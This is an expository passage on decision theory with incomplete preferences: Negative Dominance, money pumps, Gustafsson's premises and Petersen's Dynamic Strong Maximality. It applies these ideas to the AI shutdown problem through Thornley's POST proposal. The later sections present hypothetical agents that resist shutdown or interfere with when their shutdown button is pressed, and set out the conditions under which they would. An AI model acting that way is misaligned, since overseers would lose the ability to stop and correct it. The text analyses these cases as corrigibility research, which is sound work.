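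Negative Dominance also compares lotteries by their outcomes, but it requires less than deferentialism's state-by-state principle. An agent that satisfies it prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. When preferences are complete, the principle only rules out preferring a lottery whose best outcome is no better than the other's worst, and nobody disputes that requirement.

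Negative Dominance becomes controversial when preferences have gaps. Lederman returns to the consumer who has no preference about trading oranges for apples. Here (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges, and (0, 0) means making no trade. The consumer has gaps between (0, 0) and both (4, −2) and (−2, 4), but prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0). The consumer can enter a lottery with an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4). Its average result is (1, 1), which seems a good reason to enter. But the consumer will receive one of the two results, never the average, and prefers neither of them to making no trade. Negative Dominance therefore implies that the consumer doesn't prefer the lottery to making no trade.

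Lederman first attributes the problem to the averaging, which discards information about which gains and losses occur together. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) also averages (1, 1), and a consumer could reasonably prefer that lottery to making no trade without also preferring the original lottery to making no trade.

The conflict remains even if the consumer uses averages only for lotteries in which the amount of one fruit is fixed, provided the consumer also satisfies Independence. We can then get back to the original lottery in three steps.

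| Step | Four equally likely results | Compared with making no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | Equally good |
| 2 | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | Better |
| 3 | (4, −2), (−2, 4), (4, −2), (−2, 4) | Better |

In step 1, an even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as no trade, and the same goes for oranges. A coin toss between the two gambles is therefore also as good as no trade, by Independence. Step 2 adds four oranges to the result that loses four apples, and four apples to the result that loses four oranges. In step 3, (4, 0) and (4, −4) both add four apples, so an even chance of either is as good as (4, −2). Similarly, an even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4). This gives the original lottery, which the consumer must now prefer to making no trade.

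The consumer therefore can't satisfy all of these conditions:

- More of either fruit is better if the amount of the other stays the same.
- The consumer has gaps between making no trade and each of the two trades.
- The consumer uses averages when only one fruit varies.
- Independence holds.
- Negative Dominance holds.

Lederman shows that a conflict can still arise under weaker conditions. The consumer can dislike risk or value each extra apple less than the last. The consumer can also accept many trades between apples and oranges, as long as their preferences still have suitable gaps.

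### Giving up Independence

Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence. He thinks a rational person must be able to be neutral about risk in apples alone, so the third condition is hard to reject. Theories that keep Independence are already well developed, and he wants to see whether the less familiar alternative can work. The established theories give the agent a set of utility functions, and the agent prefers one lottery to another if every function scores it at least as high and some function scores it higher. If the agent is also neutral about risk in single-fruit lotteries, these theories violate Negative Dominance.

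Lederman proves that a consumer can use averages for some lotteries without violating Negative Dominance or stochastic dominance. In his theory, the consumer uses averages for a lottery if they can rank all its outcomes against each other. This covers an even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2), but not an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4).

The proof needs a better definition of stochastic dominance, because the usual one can go wrong when preferences are incomplete. Suppose one lottery gives (2, 2) with probability 0.7 and (0, 0) with probability 0.3. Another gives (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) with equal probability. For every possible outcome, the first lottery is at least as likely as the second to give a result at least as good, so it dominates on the usual definition. But it has a 30% chance of (0, 0), which is worse than anything the second lottery can give.

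To fix this, Lederman matches each portion of one lottery's probability with an equal portion of the other's. A lottery dominates if some matching makes its result at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. Here (0, 0) isn't at least as good as any result in the second lottery, so the first doesn't dominate. Hare's left box still dominates, because we can match A+ with A and B+ with B.

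A drawback of Lederman's theory is that it violates Independence. Under the theory, an even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as no trade, and so is the same gamble with oranges, but a coin toss between the two gambles is not. People who reject Independence usually argue that mixing lotteries can change the worst result an agent might face. Lederman doesn't see how that explains this case and says the violation needs a new justification.

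Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance instead. They imagine someone choosing a pay package:

| Package | Salary | Vacation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $160,000 | 35 days |
| Mystery, heads | $100,000 | 55 days |
| Mystery, tails | $200,000 | 5 days |

The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, and the plain one beats both averages. Someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last, and likewise each extra day, would presumably choose the plain package, even if they didn't prefer it to either possible result of the mystery package. Negative Dominance doesn't allow this preference.

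This example is strong for a person whose gap comes from caring about two things, but weaker for a POST agent's gaps between run lengths. Developers create those gaps by training the agent to choose at random, so the agent may not have two competing considerations to average.

### Vagueness Sure Thing

Lederman distinguishes Negative Dominance from Vagueness Sure Thing, a stronger condition that Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied in 2008. Suppose an agent has a gap between lotteries F and G, and another between F′ and G′. Vagueness Sure Thing requires the agent to also have a gap between a mixture of F with F′ and a mixture of G with G′ in the same proportions.

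In Hare's case, you have gaps between A+ and B and between B+ and A. Vagueness Sure Thing therefore requires a gap between the boxes, which conflicts with stochastic dominance. Negative Dominance doesn't require this. It rules out preferring the left box only if you prefer none of its possible contents to any of the right box's, but you do prefer A+ to A. Vagueness Sure Thing applies if there is some way of pairing the outcomes so that every pair is a gap, whereas Negative Dominance depends on every possible pair.

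| Principle | Hare's boxes | (4, −2) or (−2, 4), against (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | Prefer the left box | No verdict |
| Vagueness Sure Thing | No preference | No preference |
| Negative Dominance | No verdict | Don't prefer the lottery |
| Averaging both fruits | Prefer the left box | Prefer the lottery |

For the last row, suppose that A and B are bundles of fruit, such as (−2, 3) and (3, −2), and that a fourth orange or a fourth apple replaces the extra dollar.

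### Whether the gaps are to blame

Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue against incompleteness itself, and a revised version of their paper is titled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. They suppose that an artist's life is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a banker's, and that paying the artist slightly more wouldn't change this. A coin toss will decide which lives two people lead.

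| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | First person an artist, second a banker | First person a banker, second an artist |
| Matched | Both artists, with slightly higher incomes | Both bankers |

In the mixed lottery, each person has an even chance of being an artist or a banker. In the matched lottery, the chances are the same but an artist earns more, so each person has a better prospect. A principle called Personal Good therefore implies that the matched lottery is better overall. But neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of the mixed lottery, because every comparison involves exchanging an artist's life for a banker's. Negative Dominance then implies that the matched lottery is not better. If both principles are true, the two lives can't be incomparable.

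Counting only the people whose lives we can rank leads to the same cycle as in the three-state example, with people in place of states. This happens even though two well-paid artists may seem better than an artist and a banker, since one person gains and the other's life is no worse.

Tarsney and colleagues think people committed to incompleteness would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. This is especially natural for those who think a gap means it is indeterminate which of several complete rankings is correct. If the artist's life is at least as good, two well-paid artists are better than either mixed outcome. If the banker's life is better, two bankers are better than either mixed outcome. Either way, some outcome of the matched lottery is better, although it is indeterminate which one. But anyone who gives up Negative Dominance must also give up deferentialism, because its state-by-state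 principle is stronger.

Others might reject Personal Good, as Bader says he would, according to the paper. Egalitarians already have a reason to do so. They may prefer a coin toss that makes two people either both well off or both badly off to one that always leaves one of them badly off and the other slightly better than well off, but Personal Good favors the second.

The two principles can also conflict when preferences have no gaps. Tarsney and colleagues describe two lotteries with no limit on how many people might exist. Everyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life in the first lottery and a one-third chance in the second. But the good and bad lives are distributed so that the first lottery is certain to produce a total welfare of −1 and the second a total of +1. At least one principle must therefore fail in such cases, which weakens the argument that gaps cause the conflict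 in the smaller case.

The argument is about which lives are better, so it doesn't rule out gaps in a paperclip agent's preferences. It matters more for an AI system that serves several people with incomplete preferences. In situations like the coin toss, such a system can't satisfy Negative Dominance if it always chooses the option that gives every user a better prospect.

### What an AI designer has to choose

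These disputes affect whether an agent allows shutdown. Suppose the paperclip agent is equally likely to be watched or unwatched, and doesn't know which. If nobody is watching, a timer will shut it down early unless it resists. If someone is watching, they will let it keep running unless they see it resist.

| Option | Nobody is watching | Someone is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, short run | 3 paperclips, long run |
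| Resist | 2 paperclips, long run | 0 paperclips, short run |

In each state, the two options lead to different run lengths, so the agent has no preference between the results. A deferentialist agent may therefore resist shutdown, and it sometimes will if it chooses at random when it has no preference. Stochastic dominance, however, requires the agent to allow shutdown, because Allow has the same chance of each run length and gives one more paperclip at each length. Neutrality also requires this.

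Stochastic dominance isn't enough to decide between Allow and Resist in Thornley's original example, where resisting raises the chance of a long run from 0.1 to 0.9. Allow gives a better chance of at least one paperclip in a short run, and Resist gives a better chance of at least two in a long run, so neither option dominates the other.

The theories that use sets of utility functions don't solve this problem either. A POST agent's utility functions must differ in how much value they assign to a long run. Some score Resist higher and others score Allow higher, so the agent has no preference between the two.

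| Rule | Someone may be watching | Thornley's original example |
|---|---|---|
| Deferentialism | Either | Not settled |
| Stochastic dominance | Allow | Not settled |
| Set of utility functions | Allow | Either |
| Neutrality | Allow | Allow |

A designer could therefore train the right preference gaps into an agent, use a standard theory of incomplete preferences, and still get an agent that sometimes resists shutdown. To rule this out, the agent must also satisfy ILPACS, the premise that it won't give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference between.

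Thornley uses Negative Dominance in his proof that POST extends from trajectories to lotteries, and says that it seems to be a prerequisite for competent agency. The disagreement over the principle makes this less certain. Suppose an agent's utility functions score each run by the dollars it earns plus *c* times its length, with a function for every positive and negative value of *c*. No amount of money would make this agent prefer a run of one length to a run of another, so it satisfies POST. Suppose it must choose between a two-step run that earns $1 and a run that earns $2 and is equally likely to last one step or three. Both options average two steps, so every function scores the second $1 higher. The agent therefore prefers the second option, even though the two lotteries have no lengths in common.

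A designer who doubts Negative Dominance can still derive Neutrality if the agent's preferences are transitive and it satisfies ILPACS. The proof requires that the agent have no preference between a lottery over runs of one length and a lottery over runs of another, and transitivity can guarantee this. Suppose the agent preferred a lottery over short runs to a lottery over long ones. If it ranks lotteries of a single length sensibly, the best possible short run is at least as good as the short lottery, and the worst possible long run is no better than the long lottery. The agent would then have to prefer that short run to that long one, which POST rules out.

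## Trades that exploit preferential gaps

The ice cream customer always prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. A shop that knows this can leave the customer worse off in two ways.

A souring pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with a souring of what it started with. Philosophers use "souring" for a version of an option that is certainly worse in one respect and otherwise the same. Suppose a customer has a mint choc chip cone. The shop offers pistachio in exchange, and the customer accepts, having no preference between the two. The shop then offers plain mint for the pistachio, and the customer, again having no preference, accepts. The customer now has plain mint, but could have kept the mint choc chip by refusing both swaps.

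In a sweetening pump, the customer starts with plain mint. The shop offers to swap it for pistachio and, if the customer accepts, will then offer to swap the pistachio for mint choc chip. The customer has no preference between plain mint and pistachio, so they may refuse the first swap. If they do, they keep the plain mint and are never offered mint choc chip.

### Rules that consider one trade at a time

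Whether the customer loses depends on how they handle preferential gaps. The table compares three rules based only on the cone they hold and the cone they are offered.

| Rule | Souring pump (starts with mint choc chip) | Sweetening pump (starts with plain mint) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random across a gap | Ends with plain mint 25% of the time | Ends with plain mint 50% of the time |
| Swap only for something preferred | Keeps mint choc chip | Always ends with plain mint |
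| Swap unless the offer is worse | Always ends with plain mint | Always ends with mint choc chip |

John Wentworth once defended the rule of swapping only for something preferred, but Nate Soares later persuaded him that an agent following it could be exploited. Wentworth had pictured the agent as a committee in which every member can veto a trade. Such a committee never ends up with something worse than it started with, so he concluded that nobody could exploit it. But in the sweetening pump, the committee misses out on something better because it never accepts the pistachio that would lead to it.

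The 25% in the table understates the risk for a customer who chooses at random, because the shop can repeat refused offers. If the shop makes each offer up to five times, the customer ends up with plain mint about 94% of the time.

A rule that considers one trade at a time can avoid both pumps, but only by making the customer act as if they preferred pistachio to plain mint, rather than having a preferential gap between them. To be safe from the sweetening pump, the customer must always swap plain mint for pistachio. The shop could then offer to swap the pistachio back for plain mint, for a five-cent fee. A customer who accepted would have paid five cents to end up with the cone they started with, so they must always refuse.

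### Being allowed to lose and being forced to lose

Neither pump forces the customer to lose. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. In the souring pump, rationality seems at most to permit the swaps. Gustafsson thinks such pumps are poor ways to exploit someone, because the customer might stop at pistachio. The shop would then have swapped one cone for another, which may not benefit it.

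A customer who knows what offers are coming can also use backward induction, which means predicting what they would choose later and taking that into account now. This is difficult when a later choice involves a gap, because the customer might choose either option. Gustafsson proposes a cautious version. It rules out option A in favor of option B if some possible result of A is worse than some possible result of B, and no possible result of B is worse than any possible result of A. An option's possible results are those the customer could reach after choosing it without making an irrational choice later.

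This kind of foresight defeats both pumps. In the souring pump, accepting pistachio might lead to plain mint and can't lead to anything the customer prefers to mint choc chip, so the customer refuses. In the sweetening pump, accepting pistachio might lead to mint choc chip and can't lead to anything worse than plain mint, so the customer accepts.

Gustafsson then builds a money pump that exploits this caution. In an ice cream version, the customer holds a mint choc chip cone and knows that the shop will make up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

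| Offer | If the customer accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps mint choc chip but pays 10 cents |
| 2 | Keeps mint choc chip but pays 20 cents |
| 3 | Gets pistachio for free |
| 4 | Gets pistachio but pays 10 cents |

A customer who refuses all four keeps the mint choc chip for free. If the preferential gap between the flavors persists despite fees of this size, we can work backwards to see what a cautious customer does.

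At offer 4, the customer has no preference between keeping the mint choc chip and paying 10 cents for pistachio, so they might choose either. At offer 3, they would accept free pistachio, because refusing might lead to paying for it and can't lead to anything they prefer. At offer 2, they are in effect choosing between paying 20 cents to keep the mint choc chip and getting free pistachio. This is another preferential gap, so they might choose either. At offer 1, refusing might lead to paying 20 cents instead of 10, and can't lead to anything they prefer to mint choc chip with a 10-cent fee, so they pay 10 cents for a cone they could have kept for free.

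A critic might object that the customer would reach offer 4 only by irrationally refusing offer 3, and would then have little reason to trust their own later choices. Gustafsson answers with a proof by contradiction, which assumes that the customer trusts their later choices only at points they can reach rationally. If they could reach all four offers rationally, refusing offer 3 would be irrational, so they can't reach offer 4 rationally. If they could reach only the first three, they would accept offer 3, and refusing offer 1 would be irrational for the reason just given. If they could reach only the first two, refusing offer 2 would be irrational, so they would pay 20 cents there and should have paid 10 cents at offer 1. The customer therefore can't rationally refuse offer 1.

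### Gustafsson's premises

The full argument that rational preferences must be complete uses these premises:

| Premise | What it says |
|---|---|
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some worsening of at least one of the two options. |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives some worsening of one option, it survives some worsening of the other. |
| Decision-Tree Separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, and not on options it has already given up. |
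| Backward induction | The agent takes its later choices into account, at least at points it can reach without an irrational choice. |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could keep for free by refusing every offer. |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | It is irrational to give up an option knowingly and then choose a worse version of it. |
| Rational Decomposition | If an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, any irrational series of choices contains an irrational choice. |
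| Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact does later. |
| Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. |
| Possibility | An agent could face the four offers and be free to follow any plan for responding to them. |

Gustafsson treats Weak Insensitivity to Souring as part of what it means to have a preferential gap. He says that Completeness would have no practical content without some difference like this between gaps and indifference.

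The argument also needs a reason for caution, and Gustafsson derives one from four of these premises. Suppose the customer swaps mint choc chip for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. The Irrationality of Single Sourings implies that this series is irrational, and Rational Decomposition implies that one of the two swaps is therefore irrational. Decision-Tree Separability rules out the swap for plain mint, because the mint choc chip is gone and the customer doesn't prefer pistachio to plain mint, so the irrational choice must be accepting the pistachio. Future-Choice Independence then implies that accepting the pistachio is irrational even if the customer keeps it.

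This conclusion is strange because a customer who is certain they would keep the pistachio must still refuse it, even though they would be content with it. In the version with four offers, the customer pays 10 cents to avoid a choice that is entirely under their control. Gustafsson grants that this may seem puzzling, but suggests that people who object are assuming it would be irrational to depart later from a tie-breaking rule they expected to follow, an assumption that contradicts Decision-Tree Separability.

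His main reason for Decision-Tree Separability is that an option the agent has given up is a sunk cost. That is persuasive when considering the past would make someone choose something they like less, such as sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. But a customer who refuses plain mint because they once had mint choc chip has no preference between the two cones still available, so considering the past doesn't lead them to a cone they like less, and it prevents the loss.

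### Agents defined by their choices

Gustafsson defines a preference as a disposition to mentally rank two options when comparing them. Thornley defines preferences by behavior, so his agents need not form any ranking. This affects how well Gustafsson's argument applies to them, because proving that a choice would be irrational doesn't show that a trained network will avoid it. To predict a loss, we need to know what the network will do at each step.

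Suppose an agent in the customer's position tosses a coin whenever it has a gap, and correctly predicts its own later tosses. Suppose also that its gap covers every valuation of pistachio from a dollar less than mint choc chip to a dollar more, and that it prefers one lottery to another only if the first has a higher average value on every such valuation. It has no preference about any of the four offers, so it tosses a coin each time. It pays 10 cents for its own cone half the time and 20 cents a quarter of the time. One time in 16, it pays 10 cents for pistachio that the shop had offered for free. In total, it has a 13 in 16 chance of paying for something it could have had for free.

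So the agent usually loses, though it isn't forced to. This version of the argument assumes only that the agent keeps tossing coins regardless of what it has already turned down, which is the behavioral counterpart of Decision-Tree Separability. It doesn't depend on any claim about what is rational.

The same kind of trade works against an agent restricted only by Neutrality and Maximality. In Exploit or Invest, such an agent has a preferential gap between the certain dollar and the investment. It also has a gap between the investment and a certain cent, because the investment pays nothing in a short run. A trader could offer the agent the investment in exchange for the dollar, and then the cent in exchange for the investment. The agent may accept both swaps and lose 99 cents.

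Wide gaps make large losses possible. The customer would refuse mint with raisins, which limits what the shop can take. Gustafsson notes that an agent whose gaps persist after repeated small payments is vulnerable to a longer version of his pump, in which it pays a large sum at the start to make the exploiter leave. A POST agent's gaps between trajectories of different lengths are unlimited, so a trader who could offer it trajectories of known length could get it to swap a short one worth $1,000 for a long one, and then the long one for a short one worth $1. Thornley's answer to this trade is that deployed agents never choose between trajectories of known length. An agent that obeys Neutrality+ avoids these pumps, but not the one that targets violations of Independence.

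### Whether capable AI will outgrow its gaps

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires. Some AI researchers instead predict that capable AI systems will come to maximize expected utility, because anything else would leave them open to exploitation. Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has defended it at length. He argues that many separate theorems point to the same mathematical structure, expected utility.

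In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examines the theorems usually cited for the claim and finds that none supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy their four axioms, including Completeness, acts as if it maximized expected utility. Their theorem is not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these arguments restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem doesn't apply to agents with preferential gaps.

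Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked Completeness and so assumed that preferences without cycles must form a full ranking. The ice cream customer is a counterexample, because their preferences have gaps but no cycles.

One reader of Thornley's post replied with a small theorem of the kind he said was missing. Suppose an agent states what it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no loop of moves can extract money from it, its prices must be transitive in a certain sense. The proof is simple and correct, but an agent that can name a price for every move already has nearly complete preferences. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent must maximize expected utility. Other readers objected to Thornley's title, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly about coherence in some sense. Their objection is about the word "coherence" and doesn't affect Thornley's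 claim about what the theorems prove.

Money-pump arguments are the obvious replacement for the missing theorem, but people can deny some of their premises. Thornley observes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume Completeness. If the argument for Completeness fails, those arguments don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps.

Harris divides the case for predicting AI behavior by modeling AI as an expected utility maximizer into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and we can predict what an expected utility maximizer will do. Bales (2023) argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the case fails, but that the way it fails helps us understand how to model advanced AI.

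There are good reasons to doubt each of the three claims. Whether an AI system will avoid exploitation depends on how often it meets exploiters and how much it loses to them. Gustafsson can ignore these factors because, by Preferential Invulnerability, a single possible money pump is enough to make preferences irrational. But they matter for predicting what training will produce, because training penalizes only losses that occur. An agent that loses 10 cents a year to a shop exploiting its preferences would face little training pressure to change.

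Filling in gaps also takes effort, and an agent that does it carelessly may become easier to exploit. Suppose the customer prefers mint choc chip to plain mint. If they then settle on pistachio over mint choc chip, and separately on plain mint over pistachio, their preferences form a cycle. A shop could repeatedly charge them a little to swap each flavour for one they prefer.

The claim about prediction is weak too, because knowing that an agent maximizes expected utility doesn't tell us what it values and may not rule out any behavior. Gustafsson notes that if we could divide outcomes as finely as we liked, any series of choices would be compatible with his requirements. For instance, a customer could treat "plain mint" and "plain mint after giving up mint choc chip" as different goods. He therefore counts outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. But to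 predict a machine's behavior, we need to know which differences it actually responds to.

### The case for completing preferences in advance

Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents* gives the most developed argument that avoiding exploitation leads to maximizing expected utility. They imagine sharing a pizza, with each of them able to veto any change of topping. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Wentworth would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore be stuck with mushroom even when those two swaps would get them pepperoni, which they both prefer.

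They could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. But Wentworth takes a risk by signing, because the offer of pepperoni might never come. In their example, he values anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3. If the offer of anchovy is certain and the offer of pepperoni has probability q, giving up both vetoes is worth 1 + 2q to him, which is more than the value of mushroom only if q is above one-half. In Wentworth and Lorell's general solution, each gives up a veto with some probability, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves to more complete preferences, and that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must end up maximizing utility.

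Thornley replied that an agent that knows both offers are coming can take both, as his Caprice Rule requires, and still have preferential gaps in other situations. Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley thinks an agent can handle this by assigning probabilities to future offers, as it would with any other uncertainty.

Even for an agent that can't look ahead, completing its preferences doesn't always help. Suppose a customer who prefers mint choc chip to plain mint, and pistachio with nuts to plain pistachio, must pick plain mint or plain pistachio. In one case, a customer who picks pistachio can then swap it for mint choc chip. In another, a customer who picks mint can then swap it for pistachio with nuts. If the two cases are equally likely, the customer has a 50% chance of missing an improvement whether they always pick mint, always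 pick pistachio or choose at random. If the first case has a probability of 60%, always picking pistachio lowers that chance to 40%. So always picking the same flavour reduces missed improvements only when some trades are more likely than others and the agent or its designer knows which.

This result is weaker than the claim that gaps are always exploitable, but it still matters for safety because training could favor more complete preferences if the same kinds of trade kept coming up.

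### The premise that a defender must reject

Someone who wants to keep preferential gaps could deny several of Gustafsson's premises, but denying most of them leaves the agent open to losses. If we deny Future-Choice Independence, the customer no longer has to pay 10 cents at the first offer, but may still swap mint choc chip for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. If we deny Preferential Invulnerability, the customer's preferences may count as rational even though a shop can exploit them. Denying Unexploitability means treating the loss as acceptable.

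Rejecting Decision-Tree Separability lets the customer avoid the loss itself, because a customer who has given up mint choc chip can refuse plain mint for that reason. Gustafsson's derivation also fails, because the swap for plain mint may be irrational while accepting pistachio may be sensible. Gustafsson regards this as a form of resolute choice and argues against it.

Thornley doesn't have to prove as much as a philosopher who defends preferential gaps as rational. He can grant, for the sake of argument, that the customer has no reason to refuse plain mint once the mint choc chip is gone. He can instead reject the premise that an AI agent's choices won't depend on options it has already turned down. Whether that premise is false for a particular agent depends on how developers build and train it.

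## Plans that remember past choices, and whether the gaps survive

A customer who remembers giving up mint choc chip can refuse plain mint for that reason, which defeats the souring pump. Decision theorists distinguish several ways of making a series of choices. These differ mainly in how far the agent looks ahead and whether it takes account of its past.

### Three ways through the same offers

Gustafsson's four offers show the difference. A customer with a mint choc chip cone gets these offers in order: pay 10 cents to keep it, pay 20 cents to keep it, take pistachio for free, or pay 10 cents for pistachio. A customer who refuses all four keeps the cone for free.

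A myopic agent considers each choice in isolation. It refuses the first two offers, because it would rather keep its cone for nothing, and tosses a coin to decide on each of the other two.

A sophisticated agent works backwards from what it expects to choose later, so Gustafsson's cautious customer pays 10 cents at the first offer.

A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, picks one and keeps to it. The five plans here all have different results. Three involve a payment, and for each of those, another plan gives the same flavor for less or for nothing. The customer therefore plans either to keep the mint choc chip or to take the free pistachio. A customer who plans to keep the mint choc chip refuses the last offer, although they would have no preference about it if they considered it alone.

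| Way of choosing | What the customer does | Chance of a needless payment |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Refuses two offers, then tosses a coin at each of the others | 25% |
| Sophisticated and cautious | Pays 10 cents at the first offer | 100% |
| Resolute | Keeps the mint choc chip or takes the free pistachio | 0% |

Looking ahead makes things worse for the cautious customer, who foresees the last offer but can't count on refusing it.

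### The Caprice Rule and Dynamic Strong Maximality

Thornley's Caprice Rule applies the resolute approach to agents with preferential gaps. The agent rejects a series of trades if another available series would end in something it prefers, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule that an agent can apply afresh at every step. The rule builds on Strong Maximality, from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, the agent drops every option that it likes less than another, then drops any option that it considers exactly as good as one it has dropped. Suppose a customer prefers mint choc chip to plain mint and is indifferent between plain mint and vanilla, but has no preference between mint choc chip and vanilla. Maximality lets this customer choose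 vanilla from the three, but Strong Maximality rules it out because vanilla is exactly as good as plain mint, which has been dropped. The two rules permit the same choices for Thornley's agents, because under his definition of indifference anything preferred to plain mint must also be preferred to vanilla.

Bradley shows that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option exactly when the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Suzumura consistency is weaker than transitivity.

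Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), permits a plan if it passes two tests:

- Strong Maximality allows it, given the plans still open to the agent.
- No other plan that passes the first test was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

The second test only breaks ties, so it never makes the agent choose something it likes less than another option still open to it.

Both rules give the same results in the two basic money pumps.

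| | Souring pump | Sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| The customer starts with | Mint choc chip | Plain mint |
| First offer | Pistachio: may accept or refuse | Pistachio: must accept |
| Second offer | Plain mint: must refuse | Mint choc chip: may accept or refuse |
| The customer ends with | Mint choc chip or pistachio | Mint choc chip or pistachio |

Under the Caprice Rule, the customer rejects every plan that ends in plain mint, because a plan that ends in mint choc chip is available. Under DSM, once the customer has swapped mint choc chip for pistachio, pistachio and plain mint both pass the first test. But of the two, only pistachio was acceptable at the start, so the customer keeps it.

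DSM also protects the sophisticated customer from the four offers. At the last offer, the customer refuses to pay for pistachio because free pistachio was available from the start. The customer can predict this refusal, so they have no reason to pay at the first offer.

### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An opportunistic agent is always unexploitable, but the reverse isn't true. For example, the myopic customer in the souring pump never has to swap, but still ends up with plain mint a quarter of the time.

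The results also cover naive agents, which look ahead and choose a plan but reconsider it at every step.

| Agent | What it faces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, with Strong Maximality | No chance events | Unexploitable |
| Naive, with DSM | A known tree without chance events | Opportunistic |
| Naive, with DSM | Chance events whose probabilities don't depend on its later plans | Acceptable plans stay acceptable |
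| Sophisticated, with Strong Maximality alone | A known tree | Opportunism can fail |
| Sophisticated, with DSM | Chance events of any kind | Acceptable plans stay acceptable |

In the third row, a plan the agent finds acceptable at one point is still acceptable later, and any plan it accepts later would also have been acceptable to it earlier. Without chance events, these results need only Suzumura consistency and a known tree. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents, because by definition they never carry out a plan that was worse from an earlier point of view.

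The last row is useful for the shutdown problem. People may press the button based on what they predict the agent would do afterwards, so the chance of a press can depend on the agent's later plans.

When the decision tree includes chance events, Petersen needs two more assumptions. Under Material Planning, the agent values a plan by averaging what it would lead to in each case, weighted by probability. Preference Stability requires that the agent's preferences between ways of continuing don't change as it moves through the tree.

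Neutral agents don't satisfy both assumptions, because they violate Independence. DSM can't stop a trader from exploiting that violation, because it only breaks ties and the agent has a definite preference at each step. Petersen's theorems therefore rebut the claim that preferential gaps alone make an agent exploitable, but they don't rule out every money pump against Thornley's agents.

### Acting as if the gaps were filled

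In the two pumps, a customer who follows either rule never ends up with plain mint but may end up with either of the other flavors. An observer could predict this by giving mint choc chip and pistachio a utility of 1 and plain mint a utility of 0. These utilities form a complete ranking, although the customer has a gap between pistachio and both kinds of mint.

Petersen calls this kind of change trammelling. The worry is that after enough trades of enough kinds, an agent that avoids every loss will come to behave like one with complete preferences. Thornley accepts that resolute agents with gaps act as if they had completed their preferences when they face a money pump.

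But the ranking that fits these trees doesn't fit other choices. It implies that the customer would always choose pistachio with nuts over mint choc chip, since pistachio and mint choc chip tie and nuts improve pistachio. A customer with a large enough gap would still choose between them at random. Such a customer would also choose at random between pistachio and plain mint if no other cone was on offer before or after.

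Petersen and Eric Chen argue that no trammelling occurs when an agent knows the decision tree or can assign probabilities to its branches. Their test is which outcomes the agent may choose at the outset, regardless of which it later chooses. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it is only carrying out an arbitrary choice. Petersen acknowledges that this is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

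Wentworth objected that safety depends on what the agent does. Suppose an agent chooses at random between a plan in which people press its shutdown button and a plan in which they don't, and then makes sure its plan succeeds. The agent has a gap by Petersen's measure, but it would interfere with the button either way. This is a good reason not to treat the gap as a safety guarantee. Thornley's proposal doesn't treat it as one, since it also requires Neutrality, which rules out giving something up to make either plan succeed.

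### Choosing when the button works

Wentworth, in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, agrees that a useful agent that leaves the button alone must have preferential gaps. He worries that such an agent could improve its prospects by choosing in which cases the button is pressed, without changing the overall chance of a press. Suppose it earns $1 if someone presses the button, and either $1 or $10 if nobody does.

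| | Pressed, $1 | Not pressed, $1 | Not pressed, $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't interfere | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The agent interferes | 50% | 0% | 50% |

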